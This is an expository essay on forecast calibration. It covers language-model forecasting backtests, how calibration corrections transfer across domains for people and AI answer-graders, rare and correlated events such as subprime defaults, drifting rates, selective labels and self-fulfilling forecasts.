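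A live test of six-month forecasts takes six months, by which time developers may have replaced the model. Researchers often reuse questions from live benchmarks after the outcomes are known, as Chandak et al. and Ye et al. did with FutureX, but the test is then a backtest.

Ye and colleagues backtested their trained model and others on events from March to May 2026, and every model did worse than the crowd's forecasts. On average, the crowd gave the actual outcome about 1.5 times as much probability as the trained model did, and about 1.4 times as much as Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model in the comparison. It gave the outcome 2.1 times as much probability as the untrained model, which did no better than assigning equal probabilities to every answer. Any leakage would have helped the models, so it can't explain the crowd's lead. But stronger models existed by the time the paper appeared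 in October 2026, and a backtest can't show how they compare with skilled people on live questions.

On Polymarket questions, Turtel and colleagues' model came close to the market in calibration but was much less accurate. Its calibration error was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2), compared with 4.3 for the market, and its Brier score was 0.190, compared with 0.151. If each forecaster's calibration error were similar in every bin, calibration would account for only about 0.002 of the difference in Brier scores. The rest is refinement, perhaps because traders had more information than the headlines the model received.

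The model may be able to predict some of Polymarket's errors even though it forecasts less accurately overall, which would mean that the market's prices were inefficient relative to the model. In a simulation, Turtel and colleagues bought one share on every question, choosing the side that was underpriced according to the model's forecast, and earned $52 on a total stake of $433. Almost all of the profit came from contracts priced between 40 and 60 cents, where the bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. But the simulation assumed that each bet could be made within a cent of the last price, and a few leaked outcomes could have produced the same profit. To rule out leaks, the model would have to place its bets before the outcomes are known.

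## Does calibration learned in one domain carry over to another?

Turtel and colleagues trained their forecasting models on questions about the news and tested them on other news questions. Someone who wants good probabilities for oil wells or rare diseases may have very few resolved questions to learn from, so she would like to practise in a domain with plenty of outcomes and apply what she learns to her own. Experiments on people and on language models show that some calibration carries over. But much of what carries over seems to be a general habit, such as claiming certainty less often, which helps only if the new domain calls for the same change.

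### Training people on one task and testing them on others

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each. According to Stone and Opel, these were general knowledge questions with two possible answers. After each session, every participant received a chart of her calibration and several scores, which an experimenter discussed with her for five to ten minutes.

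Calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. Participants also improved modestly on several other tasks that called for probabilities, but not at all on two. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same pattern. About a third of the participants had seemed to use probabilities quite well on some tasks before any training.

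People who learn this quickly have probably learned something simple. Like the engineer with few forecasts, someone with 200 answers can tell that she is generally overconfident, but she can't tell what each probability should have been. She can apply the general lesson to any task, but it will help only where she would otherwise be overconfident.

Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1961 experiment in which Adams and Adams trained people on a wider range of tasks. Participants judged the percentage of blue dots among red ones on the first day, decided whether general statements were true on the second and fourth, and lifted weights blindfolded on the third. On the fifth day they had a new task, classifying 256 pairs of words as synonyms, antonyms or unrelated. Eight people who had received feedback on their calibration for the first four days were better calibrated on the word pairs than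 eight who had not. The groups were too small to estimate the size of the effect well, but varied practice may help people distinguish general tendencies in their confidence from those specific to one task.

### Easy and hard questions

In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested 15 of the people they had trained three months to a year earlier and compared them with 12 untrained people. The 500 questions asked which of two places had more people, which of two cities was farther from a third, or which of two events came first.

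The trained group had an average calibration score of 0.0055, compared with 0.0118 for the untrained group. (With 500 questions and six probabilities, a perfectly calibrated person would score about 0.002 by chance.) The trained people also still claimed certainty less often. They gave 10% of their answers a probability of 100%, and 96% of those answers were right. The untrained people did so for 22% of their answers, and 85% of those were right.

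But the trained people were no better than the untrained people at adjusting their confidence to the difficulty of a question. The researchers had classed the questions as easy or hard beforehand, assuming that two populations, distances or dates are harder to compare when they are nearly equal. For every 10-point rise in accuracy from the hard questions to the easy ones, confidence rose by only about 3 points in the trained group and about 4 in the untrained group.

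Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore warn that the trained group may have been lucky in its test. They estimate that trained people would be neither overconfident nor underconfident on a test where they got 63% of the answers right, which is close to the 67% they had scored at the end of their training. For untrained people the figure is 78%. We can use these estimates to work out roughly what would happen on other tests, assuming that confidence keeps changing with accuracy at the same rate:

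| Share of answers right | Trained: confidence minus accuracy (points) | Untrained: confidence minus accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | +6 | +14 |
| 67% | −3 | +7 |
| 85% | −15 | −4 |

On the easiest of these tests, the trained people would do worse than untrained people, because they would still be using the caution that suited their practice questions but not this test.

In the same report, the two researchers tested eight experts, including themselves. All were psychologists or research assistants familiar with studies of overconfidence. They got 75% of the answers right but were only 68% confident on average. They knew from the literature that people are usually too sure, and they overcorrected. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, a later summary from the research company where the two researchers worked, calls this a technical correction and says the experts were no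 more sensitive to difficulty than other people. The original figures contradict the second claim, since the experts' confidence rose by 6 points for every 10 points of accuracy, about twice as much as the trained group's.

An easier task can also make it look as if people have learned to judge their confidence when they haven't. Stone and Opel describe an experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which some people studied samples of European and American handwriting before trying to tell the two apart. They got 71% right, compared with 51% for people who hadn't seen the samples. They were also better calibrated, although the samples taught them nothing about confidence. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff attributed the better calibration to the task being easier. Tests of whether calibration carries over to a new domain therefore need to compare people on questions of similar difficulty.

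People seem to misjudge their confidence in much the same way on different kinds of questions when the questions are equally hard. Perceptronics reports three experiments in which people predicted events of the coming month, such as elections and sporting contests. The relationship between their confidence and accuracy was almost the same as for people who had answered equally difficult questions about the past. A forecaster could therefore learn something useful from quiz questions that are about as hard for her as the events she wants to forecast.

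### What a borrowed correction does

Suppose a forecaster works at a station where it rains on only 65% of the days she gives an 80% chance, so she learns to say 65% instead. She then moves to a second station and keeps making the same correction. If it also rains there on 65% of the days she would have given an 80% chance, the correction helps. If it rains on 90% of those days, her original forecast would have been 10 points too low, and her corrected one is 25 points too low.

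| What her 80% means at the second station | Brier score if she says 80% | Brier score if she says 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.250 | 0.228 |
| 72.5% | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| 78% | 0.172 | 0.189 |
| 90% | 0.100 | 0.153 |

In general, if she replaces a forecast v with c, and the event happens with frequency θ in the new domain, her Brier score improves by

(v − θ)² − (c − θ)² = (v − c)(v + c − 2θ)

When the correction lowers her forecast, this is positive only if θ lies below the midpoint between v and c, here 72.5%. So erring in the same direction in both domains isn't enough for the correction to help. If her 80% forecasts come true 78% of the time at the second station, she is overconfident at both stations, but correcting 80% to 65% increases her error from 2 points to 13.

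She could hedge by correcting only halfway, from 80% to 72.5%. If events she calls 80% likely happen 65% of the time at the new station, she still gets three quarters of the improvement from a full correction. If they happen 90% of the time, she scores about 0.02 worse than with no correction, compared with 0.05 worse for a full correction.

### Moving corrections between subjects

Afrin and Shihab tested corrections borrowed from other domains on their answer-grading language models. Each model read a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, then rated that answer's correctness from 0 to 1. The test used 40 questions from each of eight domains, including school mathematics, programming, reading comprehension and conversation summaries.

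For each judge, the researchers fitted a correction to 24 answers in one domain and tested it on 24 answers in another. Eight judges and 56 ordered pairs of domains gave 448 transfers, and adding more judges and a second set of answers brought the total to 1,176. For comparison, they also fitted corrections to 16 answers from the new domain that were not used in the test. They counted a transfer as harmful if the correction worsened the judge's Brier score.

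| Correction | Fitted in another domain: harmful | Brier score | Fitted in the new domain: harmful | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 34% | 0.362 | 12% | 0.278 |
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 0.267 | 9% | 0.243 |

Afrin and Shihab emphasise the contrast between 34% and 9%, but those figures differ in both the calibration method and the source of the data. Switching from Platt to temperature scaling alone, without any answers from the new domain, reduces the share of harmful transfers from 34% to 13%. The figures are also uncertain, because the 448 transfers all draw on the same eight judges and eight domains. The 95% confidence interval is 18% to 48% for the 34% figure and 0% to 24% for the 9% figure. The difference between 13% and 9% could easily be due to chance.

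Platt scaling probably does worse because its second parameter, b, can raise or lower all the probabilities, so it also learns how often answers were right in the old domain. In a fifth of the fits, the slope a was almost zero, so the corrected judge gave nearly the same probability to every answer. If 10% of answers were right in the old domain, such a judge gives every answer a probability of about 10%. In a new domain where 70% are right, its Brier score is 0.6² + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.57. Temperature scaling can't shift all the probabilities towards the old domain's rate, because it only moves them towards or away from 50%. It learns whether the judge is too extreme, and these judges were too extreme in most domains.

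The corrections also looked good because the uncorrected judges did so badly. Their average Brier score was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. In the table, only temperature scaling fitted in the new domain has an average below 0.25, and only barely. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from moving extremely confident probabilities towards 50%.

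Borrowed corrections were riskier for judges that started out better. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had an average uncorrected score of 0.299. Platt scaling from another domain worsened their score by 0.018 on average and did harm in 55% of transfers, while Platt scaling fitted to 16 answers from the new domain improved it by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. The borrowed correction worsened its score by 0.052, and the local one improved it by 0.052. One would expect this trend from the arithmetic above, since a correction more easily pushes a forecaster with small errors past the right answer. But Afrin and Shihab treat the trend as only suggestive, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only frontier model in the study.

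They also tried fitting one temperature to the other seven domains together. This gave an average Brier score of 0.251, slightly better than a temperature from a single domain, though 17% of transfers were harmful. Pooling gives a better estimate of the error the domains share, but it can hide errors they don't share. A judge that is overconfident about mathematics and underconfident about summaries may look well calibrated on the combined data.

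### Why more data from the old domain may not help

Afrin and Shihab prove that a perfect record from one weather station, plus any number of unlabelled days at a new one, can't guarantee that a forecaster will be calibrated at the new station. Computer scientists call a day unlabelled when the forecaster knows everything about it except the outcome, which here is whether it rained. She can see how often the wind blows from the west, how the barometer moves and how often she would forecast an 80% chance of rain, but she has no local rainfall records.

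The proof uses a new station where every morning looks the same. In one possible world it rains after 25% of these mornings, and in another after 75%. The forecaster's records include no rainfall from the new station, so they are identical in both worlds, and any method must give the same forecast q in both. Her calibration error is |q − 0.25| in the first world and |q − 0.75| in the second. These errors add up to at least 0.5, so one of them must be at least 0.25. A forecast of 50% minimizes the larger error, but is still off by 0.25 in both worlds.

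The proof allows the outcomes at the new station to depend on the mornings in any way. If the forecaster may assume that a given kind of morning has the same chance of rain at both stations, and such mornings occurred at the old one, she can use the old frequencies and the proof no longer applies. She can also wait for some outcomes at the new station. After 16 independent days, if she picks the world that matches the majority, she will be wrong less than 3% of the time. Sixteen days are too few to measure a chance of rain precisely, but they are enough to tell the two worlds apart because their chances of rain are so different.

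### When reweighting old cases can help

Two main kinds of distribution shift can make the cases someone has to forecast differ from the ones she learned from. In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but each outcome is still as likely as before given the same evidence. In conditional shift, those likelihoods change. A forecaster can correct for covariate shift without seeing outcomes from the new domain by giving more weight to the kinds of past cases that are more common there.

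Suppose she says 80% on two kinds of day, those with an approaching front and those with scattered showers. It rains at the gauge on 90% of the front days and 40% of the shower days. At the old station, the two kinds are equally common, so it rains on 65% of the days when she says 80%. At the new station, front days make up 80% of such days. If fronts and showers bring rain at the same rates there, it rains on 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% of the days when she says 80%, and her original forecast needs no correction.

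She can discover this by counting fronts, without measuring any rain. Front days are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as common among these days at the new station, and shower days 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as common. She gives the days in her old record those weights and recalculates the frequency of rain, which comes to 80%. In general, with w(x) for the ratio between how common a case x is in the new domain and in the old one,

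average loss in the new domain = average of w(x) · loss in the old domain

Here the loss can be any score, such as the Brier score, so she can also use the weighted record to fit a Platt curve. Unequal weights make the record less informative, so the 200 old days in this example provide only about as much information as 147 equally weighted days.

She would do even better to say 90% on front days and 40% on shower days. Those forecasts would be calibrated at both stations, whatever the mix of front and shower days. So a forecaster who is calibrated within every relevant subgroup doesn't need reweighting when only the mix of subgroups changes.

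The equation holds only if each kind of case has the same outcome probabilities in both domains, and if every kind in the new domain also appears in the old one. In practice, the forecaster must also estimate the weights. Afrin and Shihab tested these conditions with simulated data based on their judges' records. When they changed the mix of cases in a way that a plain Platt curve couldn't handle, reweighting reduced the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as well as using the true weights. Reweighting made no difference when they kept the mix the same but reversed how correctness depended on the judge's score.

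Weighting the old cases made no difference on the real transfers either, with an average score of 0.362 with or without it. The researchers had estimated the weights from the words in the questions, and a simple classifier could tell the two domains apart almost perfectly. A mathematics problem and a conversation to summarise have so few words in common that hardly any old cases resembled the new ones. The weights came out nearly equal, which left the original Platt curve unchanged. Weights based on something the questions shared, such as how many steps of reasoning they need, might have worked better, but the study didn't test this.

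Another method assumes that the proportion of right answers differs between the two domains, but that right answers look the same in both, as do wrong ones. It multiplies the odds of every forecast by the same factor. If half the answers were right in the old domain and three quarters are right in the new one, the factor is 3, and a forecast of 80% rises to 92%. In simulations where this assumption held, the method reduced the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, even though it had to estimate the new proportion from unlabelled cases. On the real transfers, it made the forecasts worse 49% of the time, and the average score was worse than with no correction.

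### Warning signs

A correction learned in one domain can fail in another even if the judge is about equally accurate in both. Afrin and Shihab give an example in which a judge says 25% half the time and 75% the other half. In the old domain, both probabilities are right. In the new domain, three quarters of the answers rated 25% are correct, but only a quarter of those rated 75% are. Half of all answers are correct in both domains, but the calibration error rises from zero to 50 points.

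In their experiments, the difference in accuracy also correlated only weakly with the change that Platt scaling made to the Brier score. The correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and only 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. If they had measured the difference in accuracy partly on the test answers, the first correlation would have been 0.44, because the same lucky or unlucky answers would have affected both figures.

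The judge's uncorrected Brier score on 16 answers from the new domain was a better predictor. But someone who has those 16 answers can fit a temperature to them instead. It is much harder to use them to prove that a borrowed correction is bad. Afrin and Shihab designed a test that rejects a correction only if its calibration error is almost certainly above 10 points. In simulations, it never rejected a good correction, but even with 1,024 answers from each domain it rejected only 13% of the bad ones.

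### Training a habit instead of a correction

Training can change how a forecaster arrives at a probability, which Platt and temperature scaling don't do, so it may be more useful in a new domain. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) investigated whether people become overconfident because they look for evidence that supports their chosen answer and disregard evidence against it. Someone who learned to look for contrary evidence could do so in any subject, even without knowing how often her 80% answers are right in that subject.

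Asking people to give reasons for or against their answers has had mixed results. Perceptronics reports that people became less overconfident, and possibly more accurate, when they had to give reasons why their answer might be wrong. In a later experiment, asking for reasons on both sides did not improve performance.

For language models, the nearest equivalent is to reward good calibration during training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained models to reason, answer a question and state their confidence. It used the rule that Chandak and colleagues started from, which gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. A model rewarded only for right answers loses nothing by claiming certainty. Under this rule, a model that answers wrongly loses a full point if it stated 100% confidence and only 0.09 if it stated 30%.

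Damani and colleagues found that this training improved calibration on both the kinds of question the models had practised and other sets of questions, while ordinary training for correct answers made calibration worse. OpenForecaster's calibration also improved outside forecasting. These results are more encouraging than those for Platt scaling, perhaps because the models learned to recognise signs of their own uncertainty, such as two lines of reasoning that lead to different answers. But a model that had only learned to state lower confidence would also look better calibrated wherever it had been overconfident. One could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better in the new domain, since lowering every number would not improve that separation.

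Some systems separate the parts that depend on the subject from those that don't. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) correct phrases such as "I believe" and "probably". Their system scores how confident an answer sounds and adjusts the score with a Platt curve fitted to right and wrong answers. It then rewrites the answer with phrases that match the new score, using a list of how confident each phrase sounds to several language models. They report that this improves calibration within the domain by up to 58%. The list describes how readers understand words, so it might well work for both law and medicine. But if a model's answers containing "probably" are right 65% of the time in one subject and 90% in the other, the two subjects need different Platt curves.

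## What can past outcomes fail to teach?

A forecaster who stays in one domain doesn't need corrections from other domains, but her own record can still mislead her. It may contain too few of the events she cares about, or many outcomes with a single cause. With enough cases she can learn how common a rare event is, and new cases can make up for outcomes that share a cause if they come from other times and places. But a longer record doesn't remove the error when the rate of events keeps changing, when some outcomes never appear in the record, or when her forecasts affect the outcomes.

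### Rare events

Suppose none of a lender's first 100 borrowers defaults. If each had an independent 3% chance of defaulting, she would still see no defaults about 5% of the time, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is 0.048. By the usual 95% standard, she can rule out only rates above about 3%. In general, after n cases without the event, rates up to about 3/n remain plausible (the "rule of three"). To rule out rates above 1 in 1,000, she would need about 3,000 loans without a default.

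A lender with no defaults in 100 loans who used the observed frequency would forecast 0%, and her first default would give her an infinite log loss. The formula (r + 1)/(n + 2), where r is the number of defaults and n the number of loans, gives about 1%. But it starts by treating every default rate as equally plausible, which implies that half of borrowers will default on average, and few lenders would expect that many. A better remedy is to start from a wider class of cases. If similar lenders had 5 defaults in 1,000 loans, she could add those to her own 100 and forecast 5/1,100, or 0.45%.

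After 100 loans, her forecast depends mostly on her earlier assumptions, including how closely the other lenders' borrowers resemble hers. These assumptions matter less as her record grows. Once she has seen 500 defaults in 100,000 loans, both methods give 0.50%.

Errors in small probabilities barely change the Brier score. If 1% of borrowers default and a lender forecasts 3% for each, she expects three times as many defaults as occur, but her score is only 0.0004 worse than if she had forecast 1%. The relative precision of her estimated default rate depends on the number of defaults rather than the number of loans. To estimate a 1% rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value, she needs about 10,000 loans, which will include about 100 defaults. A common rule of thumb allows one predictor for every ten defaults, so her data would support a model with about ten predictors.

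### Linked outcomes

These calculations assume that outcomes are independent. Suppose instead that a lender has 1,000 forecasts for borrowers in 20 towns, 50 in each, and that any two outcomes in the same town have a correlation of 0.05 because the borrowers depend on the same employers. With n forecasts in clusters of m and a correlation of ρ within each cluster, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

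The effective sample size here is 1,000/(1 + 49 × 0.05), or about 290, because each outcome's small correlations with 49 others add up. For events that happen 70% of the time, this raises the standard error of the observed frequency from 1.4 percentage points to 2.7.

More borrowers from the same towns could never raise the effective sample size above 20/0.05 = 400. Another 1,000 forecasts from 20 new towns would double it from 290 to 580.

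A fall in national house prices can raise defaults in every town. Suppose 5% of borrowers default in an ordinary year and 25% in a year when prices fall, which happens one year in ten. The long-run default rate is then 7%, and defaults on two loans from the same year have a correlation of about 0.055. A lender with 100,000 loans from one ordinary year can measure that year's 5% rate almost exactly. But because of this correlation, those loans provide only as much information about the long-run rate as 18 independent ones. If years are independent, a lender who observes seven of them has a 48% chance of seeing no fall in prices.

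Analysts of subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit, faced a similar problem before 2008. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2008) examines what analysts could have known in 2005. Most of the loan data available then came from 1998 to 2004, when house prices did not fall. The loan records also made borrowers look safer than they were, because someone who refinanced twice and then defaulted appeared as two successful loans and one failure.

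Gerardi and colleagues found that default models fitted to data through 2004 would have predicted large losses if analysts had known how house prices would change. In an August 2005 report, analysts at one bank estimated that a typical package of loans would lose 17% if prices fell by 5%. Market prices later implied a loss of 18.3%. But the analysts gave that fall in prices a probability of only 5%. One fall can't show that 5% was wrong, and they had very few earlier price cycles to check it against.

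Links between defaults mattered even more because banks had built new securities out of the loans. In *The Economics of Structured Finance*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008) describe two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default. A security that fails only if both bonds default has a 1% chance of failing if the defaults are independent, and a 10% chance if the bonds always default together. With a correlation of only 0.05, its chance of failing is 1.45%, which is 45% higher than if the defaults were independent.

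In *Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) say that a main cause of the failed ratings was overreliance on statistical models that ignored how a weak economy makes many borrowers default together. According to Coval and colleagues, the rating agency Fitch used a model that assumed house prices would keep rising. In 2007 alone, Fitch's competitor Moody's downgraded 14% of its top-rated securities in one large class.

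The best remedy is to estimate the shared cause separately from the individual risk. A lender can learn from thousands of borrowers how defaults depend on house prices, but she needs records from many periods or countries to learn how often prices fall. Gerardi and colleagues used a second set of records, which followed Massachusetts homeowners from the late 1980s and included a period of falling prices. As far as they could tell, few people in the industry had used those records.

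### Rates that change over time

The mortgage business also changed. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) examines subprime loans issued from 1997 to 2006, when lenders were selling a growing share of their loans to investors. Lenders had an incentive to choose borrowers who looked good on the characteristics reported to investors, even when unreported information suggested they were risky. A default model fitted to earlier loans therefore predicted too few defaults among later ones.

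A forecaster can respond to change by using only recent cases, but then chance affects her estimate more. Suppose the true rate is near 50% and rises steadily by 0.1 percentage points per case. If she averages the last w outcomes, her estimate lags behind the current rate by about 0.05·w points, while the standard error from chance is about 50/√w points. The total below is the square root of the sum of their squares:

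| Cases averaged | Error from chance (points) | Error from drift (points) | Total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 | 1.0 | 11.2 |
| 40 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| 80 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| 160 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| 320 | 2.8 | 16.0 | 16.2 |

Her estimate is most accurate when she uses only the most recent 80 or so cases, and its error is still about 7 points. Having a million older cases would not reduce that error. To halve it, the rate would have to drift eight times more slowly.

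The kind of drift matters as well as its speed. If the rate moves up or down at random by 0.1 points per case, the movements partly cancel, so she can average about 870 cases with an error of only 2.4 points. If she knows the drift is steady, she can fit a straight line instead. A line through the last 300 cases would have an error of about 6 points, but it could mislead her badly as soon as the trend changed. The trend would have to change eventually, because a rate rising by 0.1 points per case would go from 50% to 100% in 500 cases.

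In practice, a forecaster rarely knows how fast the rate is drifting. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give a method that chooses the window from the data. Leaving out a small logarithmic term, they prove that with high probability

error ≤ C · min over r of (1/√r + D(r))

where r is the number of recent cases used, D(r) is the largest difference between the current distribution and any distribution during those cases, and C is a constant. The method therefore does almost as well as if someone had told the forecaster which window gave the best bound. It can't beat that bound, so the remaining error from drift doesn't disappear.

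*An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023) chooses the window by lengthening it until the new estimate differs from the old one by more than a set threshold. Suppose an event happened in 62% of the last 40 cases and 58% of the last 80. Chance could easily explain a 4-point difference, so the forecaster tries 160 cases. If the frequency there is 45%, the 13-point difference is more than three times its standard error, so she goes back to 80.

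She can't measure the drift directly, because each distribution produces only one outcome before it changes (*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, 2024), so she has to compare windows like this. The paper's method also uses the data to estimate the error due to chance, whereas the earlier method required knowing in advance how much doubling the window would reduce that error. This can improve the choice of window, because chance causes less error when events are rare. With 80 cases, the standard error is 5.6 percentage points for a rate of 50% but 1.6 for a rate of 2%.

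The guarantees of calibration against any sequence of outcomes survive drift too, but a forecaster can satisfy them without knowing the current rate.

### Missing outcomes

A bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from medical testing, hiring, child welfare and financial auditing. Oil companies have the problem too, since they see results only from the wells they drill.

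Suppose a lender correctly forecasts a 10% chance of default for a group of applicants with similar files. A loan officer interviews them and rejects the half who make a bad impression. Of the applicants he accepts, 5% default, and 15% of the others would have. The lender's record covers only the accepted applicants, so she lowers her forecast from 10% to 5%, and a longer record would only make her more confident in the lower figure. If she later drops the interviews to save money, 10% of borrowers with files like these will default, twice as many as she expects.

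If the officer had used only the files, accepted and refused applicants with identical files would have been equally risky. The lender could then give more weight to accepted applicants whose files usually led to refusal. This works only if the officer accepted some applicants with every kind of file, and it can't correct for anything the officer noticed but didn't record.

Without further assumptions, the missing outcomes can leave a wide range of possible overall rates. In loan data from *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), the lender funded 44.9% of applications, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The default rate for all applicants could have been anywhere from 0.9%, if every unfunded applicant would have repaid, to 56%, if they would all have defaulted. In a simulation based on these data, testing only on funded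 applicants overstated how well some models distinguished applicants who would default from those who would not.

A lender can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much refused applicants differ from funded ones. If refused applicants would have defaulted one to three times as often as funded applicants, the overall default rate lies between 2.0% and 4.2%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops a framework for building and testing predictions when unrecorded factors influenced past decisions. The conclusions still depend on assumptions the lender can't check against her record.

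Differences between decision-makers can reveal some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a lender randomly assigns similar applicants to two officers. The strict officer accepts 50%, of whom 4% default, and the lenient one accepts 80%, of whom 7% default. For every 100 applicants each officer reviews, the strict one has 2 defaults and the lenient one has 5.6. If the lenient officer accepts everyone the strict one would, the extra 30 applicants account for 3.6 defaults, a rate of 12%. The default rate among the 20 applicants both would refuse remains unknown.

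*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses such differences to train prediction models. The researchers tested their methods on 10,459 approved home loan applications, hiding some of the outcomes. The method that estimated only a range of possible risks tended to be more stable than the one that required an exact estimate.

The most direct way for a lender to learn how often refused applicants would default is to approve some of them at random. If the true rate is 15%, 500 such loans would estimate it with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, and about 75 of them would default. A judge can't as easily release a random sample of the defendants he considers dangerous.

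Without such experiments, errors that lead to refusals can last indefinitely. A lender who is too optimistic about a group will see the defaults, but one who is too pessimistic won't lend to them and so never learns how many would have repaid. Retraining a model on accepted cases can make it worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs an example in which all the accepted cases have the same features and the same outcome. Retraining on them pushes the model to the most extreme setting available, regardless of how the rejected cases would have turned out.

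### Forecasts that change the outcome

An accurate public forecast of the mortgage crisis might have prevented much of it. Gerardi and colleagues argue that if investors had expected the defaults, they would have demanded higher returns, credit would have been more expensive, and far fewer people would have lost their homes. Researchers call a prediction performative when it affects the outcome it predicts.

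In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether a public prediction can still come true (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). If R(p) is the frequency of the event when the forecaster announces p, her forecast is calibrated when p = R(p), that is, when p is a fixed point of R. If R is continuous, at least one fixed point must exist. The frequency can't be below the forecast at p = 0 or above it at p = 1, so the two must be equal at some p from 0 to 1.

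When a forecast affects the outcome, more than one forecast may be calibrated. Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability of a run on each of many similar banks. If she announces 20% or less, depositors stay calm and 5% of the banks suffer runs. If she announces 60% or more, depositors panic and 99% of the banks suffer runs. Between 20% and 60%, the share of banks that suffer runs rises in a straight line from 5% to 99%. Her forecasts are calibrated if she announces 5% for every bank, and also if she announces about 31% or 99% for every bank.

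If she learns from past outcomes, her first forecast determines her final one. Suppose she replaces her forecast with the observed frequency after each large group of banks. If she begins at 30%, her forecasts fall to 28.5%, 25%, 17% and finally 5%. If she begins at 35%, they rise to 40%, 53%, 82% and finally 99%. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues likewise find that repeated honest correction leads to a fixed point that can depend on where the forecaster started.

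Once she settles at 5% or 99%, more outcomes will only confirm her forecast. She won't learn from them that another calibrated forecast exists, or that it would lead to far more or far fewer runs. Her Brier score would be 0.0475 at 5% and 0.0099 at 99%. Lower scores are better, so if her pay depended on her score, she would earn more by forecasting 99% and causing runs.

Performative forecasts, which influence the events they predict, can also hide their own errors. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models a self-fulfilling forecast by moving the true probability part of the way towards the announced one. Suppose an event would have an 80% chance without a forecast, but a forecaster announces 50% and the probability moves nine tenths of the way to her figure. The event then happens 53% of the time, so her calibration error is only 3 points, although her forecast was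 30 points below the original probability.

The paper's second model covers forecasts that lower the chance of the event they predict, for example when a candidate's supporters stay home because a forecaster says she is almost certain to win. If she would have had a 95% chance without a forecast, announcing 95% reduces her chance of winning to about 59%. The only calibrated forecast is about 79%.

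When R jumps, there may be no fixed point, as with rain that falls exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can still be calibrated if she randomises, even when people respond to the number she draws. The guarantee covers only tests that treat nearly equal forecasts alike. The forecaster first makes n forecasts with a method such as defensive forecasting. For later cases, she randomly picks one of the n forecasting rules that the method used. With ten such tests, the error is at most about 12 points after 10,000 outcomes and 1.2 points after a million, with 95% probability.

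However, calibration may be a poor goal when forecasts affect outcomes. In Perdomo's example, an event happens 1 percentage point more often than forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and 1 point less often if the forecast is above 50%. A forecaster who randomises between 50% and slightly above 50% passes the calibration tests, but her Brier score is about 0.25. If she always forecast 0%, the event would happen only 1% of the time and her score would be 0.01. The calibrated forecasts get almost the worst score possible because they keep the event as unpredictable as it can be.

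Learning gets harder as the response to forecasts gets stronger. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies prediction sets, which are lists of possible outcomes that must include the true one with a stated probability. In the paper, L is the strength of the response. When L is below 1, finding valid sets at the fixed point takes about 1/(1 − L)² times as many cases as it would if forecasts had no effect, which is 4 times as many for L = 0.5 and 100 times for L = 0.9. When L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee valid sets that also rule anything out.

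A forecaster could learn how people respond to forecasts by announcing different probabilities in similar cases, or by keeping some forecasts private. A school could do this with forecasts of which pupils will need extra help. But a regulator could hardly experiment by announcing a 60% chance of a run on a few healthy banks, because the announcement could cause a run.

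## Can an agent be efficient in one domain and not in others?

An agent can be strong in one domain and weak in others. For example, a chess program can beat every human player but cannot predict wheat prices. It is less clear whether an agent can be efficient in only one domain, because an observer may be able to predict its errors there using facts from outside the domain. The answer may also depend on where we draw the domain's boundary.

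### Which questions belong together

Suppose a forecaster gave a 60% chance of rain on 100 days in a coastal city and 100 days in an inland one. It rained on 75 of the coastal days and 45 of the inland ones. Her forecasts were perfectly calibrated overall, since it rained on 120 of the 200 days, but they were 15 points too low on the coast and 15 points too high inland.

Whether she is calibrated therefore depends on whether we count the cities as one domain or two. She is inefficient either way, because an observer who knows the pattern and which city each forecast is for can predict her errors. More generally, a forecaster who is efficient across a broad domain is also efficient in every part of it that the observer can recognise beforehand.

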